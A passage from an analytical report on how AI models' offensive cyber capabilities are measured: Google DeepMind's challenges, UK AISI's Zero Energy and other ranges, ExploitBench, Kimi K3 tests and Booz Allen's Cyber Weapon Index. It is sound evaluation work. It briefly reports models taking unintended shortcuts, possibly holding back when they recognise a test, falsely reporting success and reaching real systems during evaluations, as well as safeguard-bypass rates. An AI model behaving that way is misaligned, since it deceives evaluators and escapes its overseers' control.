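| Gemini 3 Pro | not given as a count | not given as a count | 11 | 75 |

The number of attempts, in the last column, matters because a challenge counted as solved if any one attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.98^N chance of solving the challenge at least once in N attempts, which is 18% for 10 attempts, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100. Some of the improvement between the first two models may therefore come from the extra attempts. Extra attempts cannot explain the further rise for Gemini 3 Pro, which had fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did have longer runs and more tools, including web search. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the scores were not strictly comparable and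 said it cared more about measuring the newest model well.

Counting only the best of many attempts suits some phases of an attack better than others. An attacker writing malware on a private computer can fail 74 times and lose only time and computing costs, but one inside a bank's network may be caught after the first mistake.

Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts in two of its eleven successes. Experts read the transcripts and counted both, judging that the model could probably have solved the challenges properly. By then the hard set was close to saturation. Google DeepMind had expected this and ordered 13 new challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several linked stages, much like a small cyber range. It wrote that the new set extended coverage to all seven attack chains, which implies that the original fifty had left gaps.

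Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google treated this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below its "critical capability level", the point at which Google expects a model to add to severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. The framework's own reasoning implies that the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that completes every stage but the last scores the same as one that fails at the start. In the invented example, AI cut the cost of an attack by more than half by helping with one stage, but it would have scored zero on a test of the whole attack. A score for each stage would have been more informative, particularly since the model solved nearly all the hard challenges for individual skills.

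By February 2026, Google DeepMind was publishing even less detail. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the description released with that model, reports greater cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro's, still below the critical level, but doesn't give the number of challenges solved. Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each problem, performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once testers accounted for the cost of running it. Attackers also pay for computation, so the cost of the AI should be subtracted from what it saves them at each stage.

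Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, so anyone citing in December 2026 the result of 11 out of 50 is describing a model from several generations ago.

### Attacks too expensive to have a history

Basing tests on records of misuse, rather than on whatever exercises are available, ties them to things attackers want to do. The focus on whole attack chains also exposed a gap in other people's tests, which according to Flynn and colleagues often left out evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a compromised system). A team that had only collected popular hacking puzzles could easily have missed both.

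But attackers in 2024 asked AI for help with what it could do at the time, or what they thought it could do. Their requests reflect the demand for weak models and may be a poor guide to what people will ask of a model that can run for a day without help.

The thirteen case studies are also limited to attacks that were worth carrying out with human labour. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a fraud takes $2,000 of skilled work per victim and brings in $500. Nobody commits it, so it appears in no incident database. If AI reduces the cost of the work to $100, the fraud makes $400 per victim and could spread to thousands of people. A bottleneck analysis of past attacks would miss this fraud, because it can show which existing attacks will become cheaper but not which attacks will become worth carrying out for the first time.

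The team knew that older frameworks did not account for attackers with AI, and it asked at each bottleneck how AI might help them. For malware, it considered programs that rewrite themselves to avoid detection. The team thus used expert judgement where records were lacking, but only to look ahead along the seven chains it had already chosen. A natural extension would be to add some attacks that experts consider possible but unprofitable, and to estimate their costs in the same way.

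### Checking the work from outside

Outsiders can check much of the reasoning, because the paper names the thirteen attacks, explains how the experts made their estimates and gives the averages. The attacks are well documented, so another group could ask its own experts to estimate their costs. If people from banks, hospitals or a national security agency produced similar shares, the case for the bottlenecks would be much stronger. Google could also learn from different results.

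Outsiders cannot check the first step because they cannot open the 12,000 records to see what counted as one attempt, how many came from the same few users, or whether a second team would have sorted them into the same seven types. They also cannot tell what is missing. Google's view of attackers depends on its own products, customers and investigations, so it has little view of what attackers do with models they run privately. Misuse records from another company, such as Anthropic, could serve as a partial comparison, but they have the same gap.

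The challenges are also private. The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of AI agents, describes Google's cyber tests as using an "internal dataset". There is a good reason for this secrecy, since it helps keep the challenges out of training data. Google did bring in outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro, who designed their own tasks. They found the model faster than people at some well-defined jobs but weaker on hard ones. Google's security team judged these findings consistent with its own results. The outside tests provide some check on the scores, but Google did not name the testers in its account, and their work could not show whether the incident records had led to the right questions.

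The records are confidential, but a better check on them is possible without revealing any victim or investigation. An independent reviewer could sign a non-disclosure agreement, sort a random sample of a few hundred records, and publish how often the results matched the team's.

### Keeping the costs current

Parts of the method have spread beyond Google. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies mapping attacks stage by stage and looking for bottlenecks where AI could help most. It also advises them to keep updating their assessment of the threat using incident reports and new tests.

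Google has updated the challenges, but the cost estimates need updating too. The experts estimated what each phase would cost someone working without AI, a sensible baseline for 2025. As attackers adopt AI, the phases it handles well will cost less and the others will make up more of the total, as breaking in did in the invented example. A test designer who uses the old shares will keep focusing on weaponisation even if it is no longer the main obstacle. The original survey needed only ten people and twenty estimates, so repeating it every year would take little work compared with building another set of challenges.

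## Hands-on testing against simulated networks: the UK AI Security Institute

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google DeepMind's 13 whole-attack challenges, and the published score doesn't show how far the model got in each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts the steps a model completes. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges that simulate company networks.

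AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. It began with chat questions, which are easy to ask but mostly test what a model knows, not what it can carry out. It then used capture-the-flag challenges like Google's, sorted by the skill they need, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely finish beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

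AISI had other reasons to move on besides running low on hard puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in the February talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already described the public puzzles AISI had been adapting as unrealistic, not complex enough, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A puzzle usually tests one skill in isolation, but an intruder in a real network has to string together dozens of steps across many machines and recover when one fails.

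### How a range works

AISI built each of its first ranges as a small network and planted a chain of flaws leading from the attacker's starting point to the goal. The model starts with access to the network. "The Last Ones", the better known of these ranges, has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

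The model works through a harness without human help. The attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. The budget covers everything the model reads, writes and reasons through, and the total climbs quickly because the model rereads much of its own record at every turn. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reused AISI's data from this range, explains that the model learns whether it has finished but gets no signal of partial progress. Letting the model know whether it has finished seems fair, since a real intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

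AISI repeats the attempt several times because the same model's performance can vary widely between attempts. It then reports how many attempts reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6, although it is a little unfair to compare only Mythos Preview's failures with all of Opus 4.6's attempts. On steps alone, Mythos Preview looks like a moderate improvement, but completions matter more to an attacker. Step counts are useful for early warning before any model finishes, although 22 of 32 steps may not be two thirds of the work because some steps are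 much harder than others.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, two identical models with a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is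 weak evidence of improvement by itself. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence. "Mythos Preview" now refers to two sets of results, so anyone citing one of them needs to say which.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses tests of the open-weight Kimi K3 and notes that by late July the feat was no longer limited to a few closed models.

### A doubling time that would not hold still

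Two ranges are too few to plot a trend, so AISI measures the pace of progress with a larger set of narrower tasks, such as reverse engineering. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times and the models' results to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

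In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February figure did not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. The tasks were the weak point, because only six were eight hours or longer, the longest was 12 hours, and AISI had few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its success rate does not fall to 80% at any task length in the data, so the length at which it would has to be estimated by extending a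 curve past the longest task.

AISI could calculate a figure only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high. The limit makes new models comparable with old ones, but AISI acknowledges that the resulting numbers understate what the new ones can do. A rough extrapolation of the trend, starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and doubling every 4.7 months, gives around 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview was reliably finishing tasks of eight hours and more.

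### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the shortage of hard tests with a new range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review its architecture. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on its computers that detects and blocks malicious activity.

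This time AISI did not build in an attack route. The models got a connected machine, no login credentials and one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section. They had to find out whether this was possible. With no planned route, there is no predefined list of steps to count, so the main result is whether a model solved the range.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Twelve successes in 12 runs is far above 3 in 10, but it does not prove that a model never fails, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in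 a row about one time in twenty.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the $500,000 salary that Flynn and colleagues used to price attacks, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's time.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and others led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median in both time and money. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this is a mistake, because the five months went into building the test and nobody was comparing human attackers with AI ones.

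The five months of construction matter because models improve in the meantime. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it doubles while such a range is being built, and at METR's latest rate it grows 2.6-fold. Designers therefore have to plan for models that do not exist yet, using forecasts that AISI has had to raise repeatedly this year.

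AISI was also struck that the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before, which may be partly because a model that can follow a planted route with familiar techniques has little need to do research.

### Whether the network was "hardened"

AISI said its results supported the "Critical" cybersecurity rating OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets two criteria for that rating, either of which is enough. The first is developing working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened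 targets, given only a high-level goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. AISI considers Zero Energy evidence for the second criterion.

Tests by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, appear to conflict with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The disagreement is mostly over what "hardened" means, since a well-configured network can still be easier to take over than the toughest commercial product. AISI's network followed many standard defensive practices, whereas Irregular tested the model against real, current software and hardware, and the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's top difficulty class.

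Zero Energy was also less protected than its design suggests. The test conditions pushed the results in both directions:

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' results |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Better than an ordinary user would get |
| No security team, human or AI, watching or responding | Better |
| A misconfiguration that gave unintended access to internal systems | Better |
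| Some Windows protections off, and no security updates from September 2026 or later | Better |
| Small network with no cloud systems, real users or leftover old equipment | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
| No internet access | Probably worse |
| No human guidance, and room for a better harness or bigger budget | Worse |

Because of the misconfiguration, GPT-6.2 Astra effectively began with a foothold in the network, so this test doesn't show whether it would have broken in from outside. The two ranges can still be compared, because The Last Ones also starts inside the network. The misconfiguration also doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, assuming that it had the same advantage. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold.

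The safeguards were deliberately switched off so that testers could measure what the model can do separately from how well it refuses. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get past them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that notices earlier attempts may close the account, so the true figure could be far lower. Still, the possibility of repeated attempts is a reason not to dismiss a result just because the safeguards were off.

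### Stopping too early

The token budget can determine a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for narrow tasks. That limit would have cut the run short, and a reader might have concluded that the model could not attack such a network.

McFadyen and colleagues studied this problem across seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity, with computing budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models generally performed better at large budgets. A small, fixed budget therefore lowers scores and can also hide progress from one generation of models to the next, which is often what testers want to measure. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the amount of computation instead of reporting one number. The upper end of the curve is informative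 about well-funded attackers, and the lower end about those with little money.

If performance is still rising when a test stops, the result is only a lower bound. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when the test stopped at 100 million tokens. Limited elicitation also makes a result a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general techniques, and a team that spent weeks adapting a harness to one model would probably get more out of it. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

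A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. It might refuse or hold back, which would make it look weaker than it is. On an older range, it might instead guess that the designers had left a way in and keep searching for it with more confidence than a real network would justify. Removing the planted route reduces that advantage.

### Alarms that nobody answers

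An intruder in a real company has to worry about being noticed. On The Last Ones, a model could trigger any number of security alerts without penalty. On Zero Energy, software could automatically block an action, but nobody would investigate.

How much the absence of defenders matters depends on how often the model's actions would trigger alerts. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then throws the intruder out. Even a model that never fails at a step would have only a 19% chance (0.95^32) of completing the attack. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would have a 72% chance. These detection rates are invented, but they show that models with perfect scores on an undefended range could get very different results against a good security team.

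Some evidence suggests that AI models have improved less at staying hidden than at other skills. On Irregular's smaller, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested earlier systems in June, also found that they left warning signs when the network had defences. AISI's ranges hardly test evasion, so their results may overstate how much the threat has grown.

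RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and describes a simpler way for a score to come out too high. One model used the progress another model had already made on the same target. Testers who don't reset the network between attempts can credit the second model with the first one's work.

Isolation matters for safety as well as accuracy. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer.

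### What the NCSC told organisations

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It had to turn a test on one small simulated network into advice for every organisation in the country. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the response at length. The NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet official security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable.

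The NCSC's inference is careful because it mostly goes from a better-protected network to worse-protected ones, which is safer than the reverse. It still may not hold, because real companies have cloud systems and staff that Zero Energy lacked, and some have people watching for intruders. Detection also helps only if somebody responds in time, and a run of the median length, 15.4 hours, could start after the office closes and finish the next morning.

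The NCSC gave familiar advice to expose fewer systems to the internet, take old ones offline if nobody can update or monitor them, and install security updates within hours instead of days. More unusually, it put dates on its assessment. It said that an organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. It also expected comparable capability to reach open-weight models during 2027, because AISI had reported that these trail the best models by four to six months.

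### ExploitBench, old and new

A benchmark can stop being a useful measure even when its tasks are real attacks. ExploitBench consists of 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to the security vendor MindFort, a model has to produce a working exploit against real versions of Chrome. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

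The obvious explanation for the 61-point drop is that the model's training data included descriptions of the older vulnerabilities. Researchers write about vulnerabilities once they are public, but the training data can hardly include descriptions of flaws that came to light after training ended. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not account for the whole drop. To separate the two effects, experts could rate the difficulty of both sets, and researchers could then compare only vulnerabilities with similar ratings from before and after the end of training.

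Even the lower score, 39%, is not reassuring, because it means the model could exploit about two in five serious, recent flaws in one of the most heavily attacked programs in the world, and many people are slow to install updates. For defenders, it is probably the more important of the two scores. It will also go out of date sooner, because this year's recent vulnerabilities will be in next year's training data.

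Irregular tries to avoid the problem with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34, so the set can still measure substantial improvement. The results also showed how hard it is to predict what an AI system will find difficult. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had classed as hard, but only 30% of the medium ones. The model also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Irregular is reporting to the people responsible for the products. Fixing those flaws will change the products, so Irregular has to compare models on the same snapshot of the benchmark.

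## Testing publicly available models: Kimi K3 and the Cyber Weapon Index

A fixed snapshot like Irregular's keeps the test the same from one model to the next. Each model must also stay unchanged, which a tester can be sure of with downloaded weights but not with a hosted service.

### Downloaded and hosted models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to test a downloaded model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of AISI. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so another team could repeat the test without Z.ai's help. It chose a compressed version, which stores the weights at lower precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers.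 It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The scores are still only a lower bound on the model's offensive capabilities. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, but an attacker could remove them, train the model further on attack tasks or write better software around it.

Even the released version can refuse often or rarely depending on how the test is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a bad purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI saw no refusals on its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

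Refusals are a bigger problem with a hosted model because the tester cannot remove them. A low score then reflects both the provider's safeguards and the model's ability, and the tester may not be able to separate them. CAISI avoided most of this problem because it had access to versions of three American models with the surrounding filters switched off, though their trained refusals remained. Most outside researchers don't have such access.

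### Kimi K3, one week after launch

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, one week after the launch. The weights were not yet public, so UK AISI and CAISI tested a hosted model, and because of the hosting setup they ran only a selection of their cyber tests.

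One was ExploitBench, in which the model gets a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit through 16 "flags", which range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses). The institutes used 41 vulnerabilities, whereas MindFort's account of ExploitBench describes 20, so these scores are not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 100%.

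The other main test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, run with its usual limit of 100 million tokens. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average score of the top American models without naming them.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
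| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones (of 10) | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32%, all of it from partial credit. It made progress on many of the flaws but did not turn any of them into a full takeover, which the best American models managed about half the time. The lack of full takeovers would matter most to an attacker who needs a finished exploit, but the partial credit would be more useful to a defender who wants warning of what the next version might do.

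Kimi K3's results on the range were almost the reverse, with a mediocre average but one complete run. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. One success in ten attempts shows that the model can finish the range but gives little indication of how often, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

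The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. On this chart, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

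Kimi K3's position on that chart has a wider 95% confidence interval than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The interval probably understates the uncertainty. The formula uses a single ability value for each model, which is only accurate if a model's skill at browser exploits is a fair guide to its skill at everything else. A model that was unusually bad at browser exploits would be placed too low, and running more browser tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the position.

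Small differences between assessments should also be interpreted cautiously. CAISI's own GLM-5.2 report, two weeks earlier, gave that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, not 24%. The difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, but far too small to affect the comparison with the American models.

The American models had their outer safeguards switched off for these tests, while Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. This is a sensible way to compare capability but a poor guide to which model an attacker would choose, because ordinary customers of the American services get the models with those safeguards on. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported, so users no longer needed Moonshot's service to run it.

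### How many months behind?

The gap in scores between open and closed models is hard to turn into advice. Defenders would rather know how long it will be before anyone can download capabilities that only a few companies offer today, so researchers express the gap in months. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one, then subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

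AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Both the 4- and 7-month figures come from GLM-5.2, which matched the four-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks but only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the cyber ranges. AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has few ranges, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

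Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models were 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier as of October. Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber ECI, and finds when the best closed model had the same score that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has now. The Decoder reported a separate estimate from Lyptus Research. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed in December and used three new ranges with stronger defences.

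| Estimate | Open model | Closed model or frontier it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, time horizons | Open models generally | Closed models generally | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
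| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 from the release of the weights |

These estimates agree fairly well considering how different the methods are, but each is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI found in May that, for AI in general, a lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, so an error of two points in a model's score would change the lag by about a month. Matching individual models is even less precise, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out three months apart and a small change in score can switch the match from one to the other.

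The lag does not appear on every benchmark. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench. Axios also reported that Chinese developers were tuning their open-weight models for cyber work, which could raise scores on familiar types of task more than general ability.

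All these lags give the age of closed models that open ones have already matched, but defenders need to know how long open models will take to match the best current ones. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". That is one result in the method's favour, but it doesn't guarantee that open models will match the next jump as quickly.

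The December match is also rough. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 3 of 10 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, these results could occur fairly often even if one model were twice as reliable as the other. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

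A model less capable than the best ones can still be good enough for an attacker. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 per exploit, before users received the update. Users without the update are exposed even if a stronger model might have produced the exploits faster or more cheaply.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

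Private firms rank models too, not just government institutes. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, and introduced its Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controlled an attacker's machine and typed one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software.

The index averages two scores. The first, for vulnerability research, measures how well models find flaws in compiled software without its source code. One target was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large production library with a real, previously unseen one. The second score measures progress through seven stages of an attack on a Windows company network, from reconnaissance to administrative control. Models attempted the attack both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen checked their progress against network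 traffic and security logs, which is a strength because models' own reports of success are sometimes false.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
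| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Because the index is an average, it can hide large differences between models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both score 38, but one was much better at moving through a network and the other at finding flaws. The institutes' assessment had put Kimi K3 clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, but on this index they are one point apart, and GLM-5.2 got further into the network.

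Booz Allen's main finding was that only Claude Mythos could complete every stage, but its table lists four models as having reached full control. The security writer Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, noticed a similar mismatch and worked out from a second chart that a model must succeed reliably to get a full score. The other models succeeded only occasionally, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try again.

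Booz Allen's account of vulnerability research is harder to make sense of. It says that all nine frontier models it tested through their providers' interfaces scored zero on the genuine flaw, then says that Anthropic's frontier models identified it and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report never reconciles the two statements. Booz Allen also says that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored near the ceiling on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. The claim may cover only some of the models.

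The index supported the claim that "only one model can do this" for only about a week. Booz Allen published the first ranking on 2 September and an update on 9 September. In the second run, GPT-6 Astra, which was absent from the first, joined Mythos on full marks, as Sanabria reported. The 28 October edition lists 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, three models at the top level of capability and new entrants in four of the top ten places (Booz Allen, 2026).

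The problem with hosted services also affected the October edition. Every American frontier provider in the index now restricts autonomous attacks in some way, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks where Booz Allen lacked special authorisation. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. The new open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash raised the highest Chinese score for attack progress from 47 to 70, against an American high of 86. Some of that narrowing is surely real, but if more American models refuse the test in each edition, Chinese models will climb the table even when the gap in capability stays the same.

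Sanabria generally liked the index, finding it simpler and closer to real crime than most hacking puzzles. Attackers want easy money, and many of their victims run the kind of Windows network that Booz Allen simulated. Sanabria's main complaint was that Booz Allen left out the costs, since even a five-figure bill might deter criminals. The bill appears to be much smaller in AISI's tests. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer ranges cost about $42. Real companies are bigger and messier, but the cost would have to rise more than a hundredfold to reach five figures.

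Sanabria also assumed that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but it describes using intrusion-detection sensors to verify what the models did and does not describe anyone responding to an alarm. If nobody did, the index has the same weakness as AISI's early ranges.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. The press release announcing the index also introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product that defends against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). The firm says that countermeasures of this kind cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but according to The Next Web, no outsider has verified that figure. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to trust the logged results more than the forecast that most of the models would reach Mythos's level within six months. It does not make the measurements wrong, and AISI has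 found much the same about what the best models can do.

### The model or the harness

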